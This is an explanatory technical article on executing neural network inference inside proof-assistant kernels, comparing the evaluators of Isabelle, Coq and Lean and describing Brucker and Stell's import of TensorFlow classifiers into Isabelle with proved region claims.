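# Executing neural network inference inside proof assistant kernels

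## What it means to run a network inside a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. The user writes definitions, states a theorem and supplies a proof, usually with a lot of help from automation, and the program checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The idea goes back to N. G. de Bruijn's AUTOMATH in 1968. By 1977, one of its users had built the complex numbers in it from pure logic, as Paulson recalls in *Why not just use Lean?* (2026). People have since used proof assistants to check the four colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, and CompCert, a C compiler. Systems in use today include Isabelle/HOL, Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) and Lean, and researchers have proved theorems about neural networks in all three.

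### The kernel and the trusted computing base

Proof assistants are large pieces of software. The Isabelle distribution had reached 133 MB by 2019 (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, 2019), although much of that consists of proof libraries. Nobody could vouch for all of this code, but only one small part, the kernel, has to be trusted, because it alone determines what counts as a theorem. The routines that search for proofs, called tactics, can contain mistakes or call outside programs, but the kernel rejects any bad proof they produce. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) calls this requirement for a small checker the de Bruijn criterion. Its extreme example is HOL Light, a relative of Isabelle whose kernel is several hundred lines of code.

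The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware that must be correct for a proved theorem to be believed: the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and the processor. Some papers, including *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), treat "kernel" and "trusted computing base" as synonyms. The distinction matters for neural networks because compiling part of a proof to machine code to speed it up adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, even if the kernel is unchanged.

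Kernels have bugs. For Coq, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year, though they think it highly unlikely that a project like CompCert would exploit one by accident. No soundness bug, meaning one that lets a false statement be proved, was reported in any release of Lean 3. For Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel, partly for speed, with features such as big integer arithmetic. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, reports that some soundness bugs were introduced while they were extending the kernel.

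In July 2026 the Lean developers had to fix two more bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July. The second drew more attention. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, on 25 July. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it depended on the second bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a plain contradiction, and the developers fixed the bug within an hour. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug. But according to the Lean (2026) release notes of 28 July, a proof could exploit this bug and a separate one in nanoda at the same time, and Kumar had demonstrated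 it.

Someone who evaluates a network in good faith is unlikely to encounter either of these. The machinery for fast computation is the more relevant worry. Coq's kernel evaluates expressions slowly, so its developers added two faster evaluators. Monniaux and Boulmé note that both are complex and that critical bugs have turned up in them.

### Two ways to accept an equation

Isabelle follows a design that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s for the LCF system. The kernel defines a data type, `thm`, whose values are theorems, and only the logic's inference rules can create such values. One of these rules, described in *Computational Logic* (2017), is the function CONJ, which takes theorems φ and ψ and returns the theorem "φ and ψ". The programming language's type checker prevents any other code from creating a `thm`. A theorem stores no record of how it was derived, a choice Milner made because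 his early experiments kept running out of memory. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, Isabelle's simplifier applies a chain of rules, each of which rewrites part of the left-hand side using an equation that is already a theorem, and keeps only the final equation.

In Coq and Lean, by contrast, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of the word, and a proof is an expression of that type. Tactics build the expression and the kernel type-checks it. Type-checking requires testing whether two types are the same, and the kernel treats two expressions as the same if they compute to the same value. This test is called conversion or, in much of the literature, definitional equality. It reduces the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 to one word, `refl`, which stands for "everything equals itself". To check it, the kernel computes 2 + 2 and gets 4. Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and Roux (2019), in *Primitive Floats in Coq*, call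 this Poincaré's principle, after Poincaré's remark that an argument for 2 + 2 = 4 is a verification and not a proof in the strict sense.

If N is an unknown number, conversion cannot show that N + 1 equals 1 + N, because the two do not compute to a common value. A type that mentions one therefore differs from the same type with the other, even though a short proof shows that the numbers are equal. Paulson, who wrote Isabelle, counts this against Coq and Lean, and adds that testing definitional equality is still a heavy computational burden. Conversion looks more attractive for the arithmetic of a neural network, where every number is known. If a Coq user rewrote the arithmetic step by step, the proof expression would grow with each step, whereas conversion does the arithmetic without adding anything to the proof. The computation still takes time, and the kernel has to repeat it whenever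 it rechecks the proof.

### A network small enough to do by hand

A feedforward neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer turns a list of numbers x into another list y by the formula

y = f(Wx + b).

Here W is a table of numbers called weights, with one row for each output and one column for each input; b is a list of numbers called biases; and f is a fixed function that acts on each entry separately. The most common choice of f below is ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer often has no f. Training adjusts W and b, which are constants once it ends.

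Before f is applied, the i-th output is bᵢ + Wᵢ₁x₁ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ. Starting from bᵢ and adding the n products in turn takes n multiply-accumulates, each a multiplication followed by an addition. A layer with n inputs and m outputs therefore has mn + m parameters and takes mn multiply-accumulates, so the two counts differ only by m. A small classifier of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as inputs, 128 values in the middle and 10 outputs, has 101,770 parameters and takes 101,632 multiply-accumulates per image.

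Now take a much smaller network, with two inputs, two hidden values and one output:

- W₁ = [[1, −1], [2, 1]], b₁ = [0, −1], followed by ReLU
- W₂ = [1, 1], b₂ = 0, with nothing after it

It has nine parameters and needs six multiply-accumulates. On the input (3, 1) the first hidden value is ReLU(1·3 − 1·1 + 0) = 2 and the second is ReLU(2·3 + 1·1 − 1) = 6. The output is 1·2 + 1·6 + 0 = 8. If N stands for the function that the whole network computes, then

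N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and the theorem to be proved reads N(3, 1) = 8.

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes a sequence of vectors, one for each small piece of text, and places other operations between layers of the form above. The main one is attention. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), a framework for neural networks in Lean, defines it as softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V. The network computes the matrices Q, K and V by multiplying the sequence with weight matrices; d is the length of a row of Q, M is a mask that stops some positions from drawing on others, and softmax turns each row into positive numbers that add up to 1. The product QKᵀ multiplies computed values by each other, and the work it takes grows with the square of the length of the text. Softmax also needs exponentials, which can rarely be written exactly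 as fractions, whereas a ReLU network with rational weights and inputs computes only rational numbers. Still, most of a typical transformer's parameters are in ordinary weight matrices, where each one takes about one multiply-accumulate per piece of text.

### One input, or every input in a region

N(3, 1) = 8 is a single-input claim, which specifies the network's output on one input. A region claim covers every input in a stated set. For example, the same network satisfies N(x₁, x₂) ≥ 3 whenever 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. The proof takes two lines. In that square, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at least 3, so the second hidden value is at least 3, and the first hidden value cannot be negative because it is the output of a ReLU.

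People worried about safety mostly want region claims. A slight change to an image, often one a human expert would hardly notice, can make a network misclassify it. Brucker and Stell's *Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks for Classification in Isabelle/HOL* gives autonomous cars and medical diagnosis as settings where such an error could kill people. Test runs cannot settle a region claim, because the square contains infinitely many points. Even counting only numbers in the common 32-bit format, it contains about nine quadrillion pairs.

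Both kinds of claim contain a computation that grows with the network. The small example shows why. If any one of its nine parameters changes by a hundredth, N(3, 1) is no longer 8. A proof that ignored a parameter would also go through for the altered network, where the theorem is false, so a correct proof has to use all nine. In a larger network, some parameters don't affect the output on a given input because a ReLU has set the value they multiply to zero, but then the proof must establish that the value is zero. In ordinary mathematics, a pattern can replace a long computation, as when a formula gives the sum of the first million integers. Trained weights come from a numerical search, and in general no shorter description of them is known. A theorem about a billion weights therefore has a billion constants in its statement, and the default way to prove it is to do the arithmetic.

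### Proof by reflection

Doing that arithmetic one logical rule at a time is impractical beyond small sizes, so the standard approach in Coq and Lean is proof by reflection. For example, suppose "even" is defined by two rules, that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is. A direct proof that 1000 is even applies the second rule 500 times. With reflection, one instead writes a program that takes a number and returns true or false, proves once that the number is even whenever the program returns true, and then runs the program on 1000. *MirrorShard* (2013) describes the gain as replacing many proof steps with a single proof step plus a computation.

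For a network it goes as follows.

1. Write a program `run`, inside the logic, that takes a list of layers and an input and returns an output. It can use whatever representation of numbers and matrices is quick to compute with.
2. Prove that for every network and every input, `run` returns the value that the mathematical definition assigns. The proof goes by induction over the layers and mentions no particular weights, so nobody has to repeat it for the next network.
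3. Apply that theorem to the network at hand. For the example, what remains to be shown is that `run` on the nine parameters and the input (3, 1) gives 8. The kernel computes the left side, gets 8, and `refl` finishes the proof.

Apart from the weights themselves, the finished proof is as short for a billion parameters as for nine. Only the third step gets slower.

Claims about a region fit the same scheme but use a different program, which takes a network, a region and a bound and returns true or false. Its correctness theorem only needs to state that if the program returns true, the bound holds at every point of the region. A false result proves nothing, and the bound may still hold.

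Isabelle has no conversion of this kind, so its users run the program through one of several evaluators. Some use only the kernel's inference rules, while others require more trust. Bertholon and colleagues list large proofs that rely on reflection, including Gonthier and Werner's verification of the four colour theorem in Coq and the checking of long records produced by Boolean satisfiability solvers. The method is therefore well tried, but it is not yet clear whether the third step can be fast enough for matrices of useful size.

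### What a checked theorem is worth

A proof adds little if all anyone wants is the example network's output on (3, 1), because ordinary software can compute the answer, 8, in far less time than it takes to state the theorem. A kernel-checked proof is more useful for claims about whole regions of inputs, which tests cannot establish, and for results that somebody wants to build on. Unlike a program's output, a theorem about a network can serve as a premise in a larger proof, such as one showing that a vehicle under the network's control keeps its distance. The theorem also specifies exactly which function it concerns, and other people can recheck its proof with a checker they wrote themselves.

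Running a network inside a proof assistant leaves much about the deployed system unverified. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software, follows Robert Pollack in dividing the question of trust into two parts. The first is whether the proof is derivable in the formal system, which a small checker can settle. The second is whether the theorem means what people take it to mean, which no checker can settle. If a definition of matrix multiplication had rows and columns swapped, the kernel would accept correct proofs about the wrong function.

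This second part is unusually easy to get wrong with neural networks, because the network in the theorem is a copy. Someone exported the weights from the training software and converted them into definitions, while the deployed version runs on other libraries, often on a graphics processor that rounds after nearly every operation. Rounding doesn't affect the example, since small whole numbers are exact in floating-point arithmetic, but a trained network's real output will usually differ from the exact one in the last digits. George and colleagues list more ordinary mistakes: wrong tensor shapes, a different padding convention at the edge of an image, and a mismatch in how the input data were prepared. Any of these can leave a proof valid for a computation that nobody intended to run. A theorem about a network's output also doesn't show that the output is right. For example, a proof that the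 network labels a certain picture "speed limit" is valid even if the picture shows a stop sign.

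## How proof assistants carry out a computation

On the input (3, 1), the first hidden neuron of the example network computes 1·3 + (−1)·1. Its bias is zero and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the theorem to prove is

1·3 + (−1)·1 = 2.

Isabelle, Coq and Lean all prove this instantly. Together they have eight ways to do it, and on longer computations the slowest can take more than a hundred times as long as the fastest.

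Much of the difference comes from how the logic represents numbers. Coq's standard integers are data structures made of binary digits. The symbol `xH` stands for the leading 1, and `xO` and `xI` append a 0 and a 1 respectively, so 2 is `xO xH` and 3 is `xI xH`. An outer symbol, `Zpos` or `Zneg`, adds the sign. Multiplication is a recursive function that processes these digits one at a time. Isabelle's integers have the same structure under other names.

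### Isabelle: rewriting, or running ML

The method `code_simp` uses the simplifier to rewrite the left-hand side with the equations that define multiplication and addition. The simplifier turns 1·3 into 3 and (−1)·1 into −1. Then it turns 3 + (−1) into a subtraction of digit strings, which comes to 2, and turns 2 = 2 into "true". Each rewrite is a theorem about a small expression, and the kernel needs further inferences to apply it to the whole statement, so even this neuron takes dozens of inferences. Isabelle's official documentation gives this method the highest rating for trustworthiness but lists its speed as only the simplifier's usual speed.

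A second method, `normalization`, translates the defining equations into functions in ML, the language Isabelle is written in, and runs them. An ordinary ML program can compute only with known values, so it could not do the multiplication if the neuron's second input were an unknown x. This method uses normalization by evaluation, which would return a partly evaluated expression that still contains x. To do this, it tags every value as a function, a piece of data or an expression that cannot be evaluated further. When the program finishes, the method translates the value back into a logical expression, a step called readback. For the neuron, this expression is "true". The kernel performs none of the arithmetic. Isabelle instead accepts the result as an oracle theorem, which carries a label showing that it relies on an outside procedure.

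The tags slow the computation somewhat. In *Conversion by Evaluation*, Boespflug (2010) reduced the time for a function call in such a scheme to within a few percent of the underlying language's own. But a year later he and two colleagues built a version for Coq without tags, which ran two test programs 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast as their tagged version.

`eval` is the fastest of the three methods, but it cannot handle unknowns. It uses Isabelle's code generator, which can produce Standard ML, OCaml, Haskell or Scala (Haftmann, 2025, *Code generation from Isabelle/HOL theories*). Isabelle compiles and runs the generated Standard ML and gets back only a yes or no, again as an oracle theorem. With a standard library loaded, the generator replaces Isabelle's digit strings with ML's own integers, and the neuron becomes two multiplications and one addition in machine code.

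Paulson (2025), in *Computing huge Fibonacci numbers, by proof and by code*, found that generated code took about 10 seconds to compute the 44th Fibonacci number using the naive definition, which adds the two previous numbers and recomputes each from scratch. This requires about 1.13 billion additions, so each took roughly 9 nanoseconds, including function calls. He used Isabelle's `value` command, which returns the answer without proving a theorem, but `eval` relies on the same generated code.

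### Coq: an interpreter and two compilers

In Coq, the whole proof of the neuron's equation is `eq_refl`, Coq's name for `refl`. The kernel has to confirm that this proof, whose type is 2 = 2, also has the type 1·3 + (−1)·1 = 2. By default it uses lazy conversion, which Melquiond (2026) describes in *Rocq's Conversion and Reduction Engines*. If two expressions have the same shape, the kernel compares them part by part, from right to left. Otherwise a heuristic picks a definition to unfold, and the kernel tries again. Here the right-hand sides already agree. The left-hand sides are the digit string for 2 and an addition, so the kernel unfolds the addition. To add the two products, it has to evaluate the multiplications, and it then gets the digits of the answer.

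Lazy conversion can save a lot of computation. Melquiond gives the example of the factorial of 15 and 15 times the factorial of 14, which the kernel can recognise as equal without computing either. With Coq's simplest representation of numbers, the result would be a chain of 1.3 trillion symbols. This shortcut isn't available for a neural network, because one side of the equation is a long calculation and the other is a plain number. The kernel has to do all the arithmetic, which it does by traversing expressions stored as trees.

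The tactic `vm_compute` replaces the tree walk with bytecode, a list of simple instructions for a virtual machine. Grégoire and Leroy (2002), in *A Compiled Implementation of Strong Reduction*, adapted this machine from the one that runs OCaml bytecode. On this machine, the number 3 is a block of memory that is tagged `Zpos` and points to the digits. To compute 1·3, the machine puts both numbers on a stack and jumps to the compiled code for multiplication. That code reads a tag, jumps to the branch for that case and allocates new blocks for the answer. The machine never rewrites an expression or creates a theorem along the way.

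The machine still has to handle unknowns, because the statements that Coq compares often contain variables. Grégoire and Leroy represent unknowns with a special block called an accumulator, which the machine can call like any function but which only collects its arguments. If the second input were x, the multiplication code would find the accumulator's tag, which is 0, and store the unfinished case distinction for later. The code has to read the tag anyway to choose a branch, so accumulators add essentially no time to a calculation in which every number is known.

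The finished proof is still `eq_refl`, but it now has a marker, `<:`, that makes the kernel use the bytecode machine. When a user runs `vm_compute` interactively, the computation happens twice, once when the tactic runs and again when the kernel checks the finished proof. A variant, `vm_cast_no_check`, skips the first computation.

With `native_compute`, Coq translates the expression into an OCaml program, compiles it with the unmodified OCaml compiler, then loads and runs the resulting machine code. *Full reduction at full throttle* (Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire, 2011) describes the translation, which turns Coq's data types into OCaml data types and Coq's case distinctions into OCaml case distinctions, each with an extra branch for accumulators. Compiling isn't worthwhile for one neuron, since starting the compiler takes far longer than the arithmetic, but compilation time doesn't grow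 with the number of inputs on which the same code runs. The Rocq 9.1.0 documentation lists the conversion test based on native compilation among the kernel's modules.

Both compilers also avoid repeating work between proofs. According to Melquiond, Coq compiles definitions ahead of time, stores the compiled code in library files and caches a constant's value after evaluating it. This is useful for a neural network, whose weights can be one large constant that many theorems share.

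### Lean: decision procedures

Lean's tactic `decide` works on any statement that has a decision procedure, a function that returns either a proof of the statement or a proof of its negation. The library has one for equality of integers. The proof that `decide` builds depends on this function evaluating to "true" for the neuron's equation, which the kernel checks by reducing the function call. Lean represents an integer as a natural number with a case for the sign, so the kernel unfolds the definitions of integer multiplication and addition to handle the signs, but computes 1·3 and 3 − 1 with its built-in routines for big natural numbers. By default, the tactic evaluates the call first and the kernel then evaluates it again, as in Coq. The option `+kernel` skips the tactic's evaluation.

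The tactic `native_decide` runs the decision procedure as an ordinary Lean program, outside the logic. If the program returns "true", an axiom allows Lean to accept the proposition as a theorem. Despite the tactic's name, Lean interprets functions from the user's own files unless the project has compiled them beforehand.

### Where the time goes

Coq's simplest natural numbers, the type `nat`, are unary. Three is S(S(S O)), where O is zero and S means "one more". This definition makes proofs by induction easy but arithmetic on large numbers impractical. If a weight of 0.7312 is stored as 7,312 and multiplied by a pixel value of 255, the product is a chain of 1,864,560 S's. *Towards primitive data types for COQ* (Dénès, 2013) quotes Coq's warning that a stack overflow could occur with numbers somewhere between 5,000 and 70,000, depending on the system.

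In binary the same product has 21 digits, and the multiplication takes a few dozen digit steps. Dénès calls the gain exponential but still finds binary numbers too limited for heavy computation. Each digit step involves a case distinction and usually a new block of memory, while a processor multiplies two numbers of this size in a single instruction. An Inria blog post written shortly before Coq 8.5 came out timed a naive Fibonacci program with about 1.35 million additions of binary integers. It took 16 seconds under Coq's lazy evaluator, 2.3 seconds under `cbv`, an interpreter that evaluates arguments first, and 0.2 seconds under `vm_compute`. That is 12, 1.7 and 0.15 microseconds per addition, including the function calls.

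Assuming, as a guess, that one multiply-accumulate takes as long as ten of these additions, the digit classifier's 101,632 multiply-accumulates would take about 12 seconds per image under lazy evaluation and 0.15 seconds under `vm_compute`, provided its numbers stayed this small. Arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts is slower. Bertholon and colleagues found in 2019 that arithmetic on floating-point numbers built from pairs of integers ran about a thousand times slower in Coq than in an equivalent OCaml program, so they added hardware floating-point numbers to Coq.

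An evaluator can also waste time by repeating work. If a function returns x + x and the evaluator copies a long calculation into both places, the calculation runs twice. Every hidden value in a network feeds every neuron of the next layer, so the copies multiply quickly. In the digit classifier, each of the 10 outputs uses all 128 hidden values. An evaluator that doesn't reuse results would compute the hidden layer 10 times, raising the total from 101,632 multiply-accumulates to about a million. If a second hidden layer of 128 values followed the first, the evaluator would compute the first layer 1,280 times.

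Lazy evaluators avoid this by storing a delayed calculation once and overwriting it with its value when it's first needed. Evaluators that compute arguments before calling a function also avoid it, but they may compute things nobody uses. In Grégoire and Leroy's tests, neither strategy was always faster. Computing the factorial of 9 in unary took 466 seconds with Coq's old lazy interpreter and 61.6 seconds with the interpreter that computes arguments first. Checking only whether the factorial was even took 4.82 seconds with the lazy interpreter and 46.9 seconds with the other.

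The same pair of tests shows how much the form of the answer affects running time. On the bytecode machine, the factorial of 9 took 14.2 seconds and its parity took 0.447, even though computing the parity requires computing the factorial first. Nearly all of the 14.2 seconds went into readback, in which Coq turned 362,880 blocks of memory back into an expression. Comparing two results as values, without readback, is much faster. Grégoire and Leroy's machine took 0.096 seconds to check that two different programs give the same factorial of 8. A theorem about a network is therefore faster to check if it is stated so that the program itself compares the output with the claimed numbers and returns "true". The kernel then compares only one symbol, however many outputs the network has.

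Sometimes a computation gets stuck because the evaluator reaches a name whose definition it cannot unfold. Coq hides the contents of a proof that ends with the keyword `Qed`. This is normally harmless, since programs rarely need to use the contents of a proof. But the Inria post describes an attempt to run the CompCert compiler inside Coq in which an automatically generated equality test did need them. The test returned a 40-line expression instead of a yes or no. Unhiding the proof produced a 200-line expression, stuck on a different lemma. Replacing the generator of these tests solved the problem. Matrices that carry proofs about their dimensions could cause the same trouble.

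### Published speed comparisons

Grégoire and Leroy ran their tests with Coq 7 on a 1 GHz Pentium III with 256 MB of memory. Their most realistic test came from the proof of the four colour theorem, in which a program checks many small maps. The bytecode machine was 33 to 45 times faster than the old interpreter. On the largest set of maps, the interpreter ran out of memory, while the bytecode machine finished in 69.6 seconds. For proofs with little computation, such as Coq's standard library, the bytecode machine was 3% slower because Coq spent time compiling expressions that needed no evaluation. When they extracted the map-checking program from Coq and compiled it with OCaml's native compiler, it ran 3.5 to 5.6 times faster than on the bytecode machine.

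Boespflug and colleagues set out to close that gap. They used a development version of Coq on 64-bit and 32-bit machines, each with 4 GB of memory. These are their 64-bit results:

| Test program | Lazy reduction | Bytecode | Native code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary decision diagrams (checking a logical formula) | 4 min 53 s | 21.98 s | 11.36 s |
| Four colour theorem, map checking | not tested | 3 h 7 min | 34 min 47 s |
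| Lucas–Lehmer primality test | 10 min 10 s | 29.80 s | 8.47 s |
| 2×2×2 Rubik's cube | out of memory | 15.62 s | 4.48 s |
| Cooper's algorithm (eliminating quantifiers) | not tested | 48.20 s | 9.38 s |
| 2²⁷ trivial recursive calls | 2 min 27 s | 14.32 s | 1.05 s |

Native code was mostly two to five times faster than bytecode, but almost 14 times faster on the last test. That test allocates no memory, so it measures only the evaluator. Each call took about 1.1 microseconds with lazy reduction, 107 nanoseconds with bytecode and 8 nanoseconds with native code. A network built from digit strings allocates memory constantly and will behave more like the other programs. The same test took 76% of the `native_compute` time when extracted from Coq as an OCaml program, so a better evaluator could gain little more, and further speedups have to come from changing how numbers and matrices are represented.

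Later figures from Coq agree fairly well. According to the Inria post, CompCert ran under `vm_compute` at 15% of the speed of the normally compiled version, or six to seven times slower. Bertholon, Martin-Dorel and colleagues (2023) timed a matrix factorisation with emulated floating-point numbers in *Hardware floating-point computations in Coq*, and native code was 3.9 times faster than bytecode. This is probably the most relevant of these tests for a neural network, since a matrix factorisation also consists mostly of multiply-accumulates. Melquiond's 2026 account describes essentially the same two compilers, so the ratios should still be a reasonable guide even though the times in seconds are long out of date.

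None of these tests included Isabelle or Lean. The speeds in the table below are therefore comparable only within one system.

| Evaluator | Mechanism | Relative speed | Does the kernel perform the computation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle `code_simp` | Rewriting with proved equations | Slowest of Isabelle's three | Yes, one inference at a time |
| Isabelle `normalization` | Equations run as ML functions on tagged values, then readback | Between the other two | No, an oracle supplies the result |
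| Isabelle `eval` | Generated ML code, compiled | Fastest of the three, about 9 ns per addition in Paulson's test | No, an oracle supplies the result |
| Coq lazy conversion | Unfolding definitions on expression trees | Baseline for Coq | Yes |
| Coq `vm_compute` | Bytecode on a modified OCaml machine | Roughly 10 to 100 times the baseline | Yes, with its built-in bytecode machine |
| Coq `native_compute` | Translation to OCaml, then machine code | Mostly 2 to 5 times bytecode, after compilation | Yes, but by running code from the OCaml compiler |
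| Lean `decide` | Reduction of a decision procedure, with built-in big-number arithmetic | Slower than `native_decide` on long computations | Yes |
| Lean `native_decide` | The decision procedure run as an ordinary program | Faster of Lean's two, especially with code compiled in advance | No, a postulate supplies the result |

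## Trained TensorFlow classifiers in Isabelle/HOL

Achim Brucker and Amy Stell of the University of Exeter built a tool that loads trained neural networks from TensorFlow, a machine learning framework, into Isabelle, where users can run them and prove theorems about them. The work began with their 2023 paper and continued in Stell's 2025 doctoral thesis. Brucker and Stell's *Formalizing Neural Networks* (2026) describes the code, which is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of Isabelle developments.

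Their motive is certification. The railway software standard EN 50128 and the Common Criteria for computer security require a mathematical specification of the system at their highest assurance levels. Unlike an ordinary program, a trained network has no source code that people can read and analyse, only its weights. Brucker and Stell therefore turn the weights into a definition in Isabelle's logic and prove theorems about that definition.

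### From a weight file to a definition

TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of TensorFlow, saves a network as two files. A JSON file describes the layers and gives the name, shape and number format of each table of weights. A binary file holds the values in those tables as 32-bit floating-point numbers (float32), which take four bytes each. The smallest example in the archive entry has two weights and one bias, so its binary file is 12 bytes long.

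The command `import_TensorFlow` reads both files, puts the decoded numbers into the JSON structure and passes the result to an encoder, which writes the Isabelle definitions. The user can choose an encoder that produces a graph of neurons and weighted connections, a list of layers with weights stored in lists, or a list of layers with weights stored in matrices. Brucker and Stell recommend the second for verifying a particular network. The import supports 18 activation functions (the f in f(Wx + b)) but only fully connected layers, so it cannot handle the convolutional layers common in image recognition or the attention layers of a transformer.

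The importer writes each weight as a decimal with at most nine significant digits, which becomes a fraction in Isabelle. For example, one weight in the compass network described below is 0.04108836501836777 to 16 digits, and Isabelle's definition uses 41,088,365/1,000,000,000, which differs from it by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. A float32 number is always a whole number times a power of two, and most of the imported fractions are not, so they don't exactly equal the trained weights. Isabelle calculates with the fractions exactly, but the network in the theorem differs slightly from the trained one before any arithmetic takes place.

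Activation functions that contain an exponential need separate treatment because Isabelle cannot compute their values exactly. For example, the archive entry defines the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) and a version that replaces the exponential with the polynomial 1 + x + x²/2! + … + xⁿ/n!, for any n the user picks. The polynomial version is computable but can be badly wrong: with n = 2 and v = 3, it gives 0.29 instead of 0.95. TensorFlow has no counterpart to the polynomial versions, so someone who substitutes one is verifying a different network unless n is large enough for the values that occur. Users can instead prove bounds on the exponential with a small proof method in the entry, which calls Isabelle's `approximation` procedure at a precision of 15, then 30, 60 and 120 until one succeeds.

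After writing the definitions, the importer proves that they form a valid network, for example that every activation function used has an entry in the network's table of functions. For a compass network that Brucker and Stell typed in by hand, this check splits into five conditions. The simplifier proves four, and `normalization` proves the fifth. For imported networks, a setting selects `eval`, `nbe` (normalization, the default) or `safe` (`code_simp`) as the proof method. With a fourth value, `sorry`, Isabelle accepts the conditions without proof.

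None of this protects against a mistake in the decoder, such as reading the weights in the wrong order, because the decoder is unverified ML code. So Brucker and Stell also use a second command to import TensorFlow's predictions on some test inputs, and prove that the network in Isabelle gives nearly the same answers on those inputs.

### The compass classifier

The compass network classifies a 3 by 3 pixel image as north-west, north-east, south-east or south-west. The four images resemble arrows. The north-west image has the rows 1 1 1, 1 1 0 and 1 0 1, where 1 is a dark pixel, so its solid corner is at the top left. The network has nine inputs, three hidden units and four outputs, which gives 9·3 + 3 + 3·4 + 4 = 46 parameters and 39 multiply-accumulates.

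Each theorem about this network's classifications covers a single input. To prove that the network recognises the north-west arrow, Isabelle evaluates it on nine known numbers and checks that the largest output is at position 0, which stands for north-west. Each of the four arrows has one such lemma, and `eval` proves them all.

The lemmas about TensorFlow's predictions allow for a small difference because TensorFlow rounds and Isabelle doesn't. For the version with lists, `normalization` proves that the outputs on four test inputs are within 0.001 of TensorFlow's. A further lemma, proved by `eval`, covers the whole test file with a tolerance of 0.000001. A scrambled weight table would almost certainly have failed this test, but passing it doesn't prove that the two networks are the same function. Both layers of the compass network use the identity as their activation function, so the network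 is one linear formula in nine variables plus a constant. Four inputs are too few to determine such a formula completely, which would take the values at ten well-chosen inputs.

The compass network is also an easy case because it has no nonlinear activation function. Its two layers could be combined into a single layer with 36 weights and four biases, and proofs about it don't need separate cases for active and inactive neurons.

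### The line classifier

The second network in the archive does have such a distinction. It takes a 2-by-2 greyscale image, with pixel values from 0 (white) to 1 (black), and classifies it as containing a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. It has four inputs, 16 hidden neurons and three outputs, so it has 131 parameters and performs 112 multiply-accumulates. Each hidden neuron applies a step function, which returns 0 if its argument is zero or less and 1 otherwise.

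For this network Brucker and Stell prove region claims. Since `eval` can't handle unknown inputs, they use the simplifier, which expands the definition of the network on four unknown pixels and collects what is left into a closed formula. Call the pixels a, b, c and d, in the order of the input list. The formula depends on them only through the sum

y = 2(a + 2b + 4c + 8d).

The second output is 1 if 5 < y ≤ 7 or 23 < y ≤ 25, and the third is 1 if 9 < y ≤ 11 or 19 < y ≤ 21. Each is 0 otherwise. The first output is 1 exactly when the other two are both 0. If the list gives the image's pixels row by row, the second output means a horizontal line, the third a vertical line and the first no line. For example, a black top row has a = b = 1 and c = d = 0, so y = 6 and the answer is "horizontal".

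Given the formula, proving claims about noisy images takes one more call to the simplifier. One lemma is that the answer remains "horizontal" whenever a and b are between 0.96 and 1 and c and d are between 0 and 0.04. This is easy to check by hand, since the smallest possible y is 2(0.96 + 1.92) = 5.76 and the largest is 2(1 + 2 + 0.16 + 0.32) = 6.96, both between 5 and 7. If the white pixels c and d could go up to 0.05, the largest y would be 7.2 and the claim would be false.

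Two of the other lemmas have no margin. One covers a vertical line with every pixel within 0.05 of pure black or white. The largest y is then 2(1 + 0.1 + 4 + 0.4) = 11, which equals the threshold, so the lemma is true only because the step function returns 0 at zero. The lemma for the other vertical line, which allows white pixels to reach 0.1, meets its threshold of 21 in the same way. Exact arithmetic decides such cases correctly, but a program that rounds could get them wrong.

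The formula also shows how fragile the classifier is. With a perfect black top row, darkening only the last pixel from 0 to 0.07 raises y to 7.12, and the network reports no line. Brucker and Stell acknowledge that the network classifies clean black lines with 100% accuracy but is not very resilient to small changes.

Other lemmas establish that, for any four real inputs, the output is always [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] or [0, 0, 1], so the network never gives an ambiguous answer, and that the largest output always exceeds the next by at least 1.

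The following table shows how Brucker and Stell prove the main lemmas. Lemmas that rely on `eval` or `normalization` are oracle theorems.

| Network | Version | What the lemma states | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass | Graph | Four predictions within 0.0001 of TensorFlow's | `normalization` |
| Compass | Lists | Four predictions within 0.001 | `normalization` |
| Compass | Lists | Whole test file within 0.000001 | `eval` |
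| Compass | Lists | Correct class for each arrow | `eval` |
| Compass | Matrices | The same three statements | `eval` |
| Line | Lists | Closed formula, constant answer for noisy lines, whole test file within 0.000001 | Simplifier |
| Line | Matrices | Closed formula | Simplifier and `normalization` |
| Line | Matrices | Constant answer for noisy lines | Simplifier, `normalization` and `argo`, a solver for linear inequalities |

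### Why the closed formula is so short

The line classifier's formula is short because the network's weights follow a pattern. Every hidden neuron that affects the answer tests the same sum y, whose coefficients are 2, 4, 8 and 16. In effect, the network encodes the four pixels as a binary number and checks whether that number represents a line. Brucker and Stell report that they trained the network in TensorFlow, but the usual training methods would be unlikely to produce weights this regular. Those methods rely on the slope of the activation function, and a step function has slope zero everywhere except at the jump.

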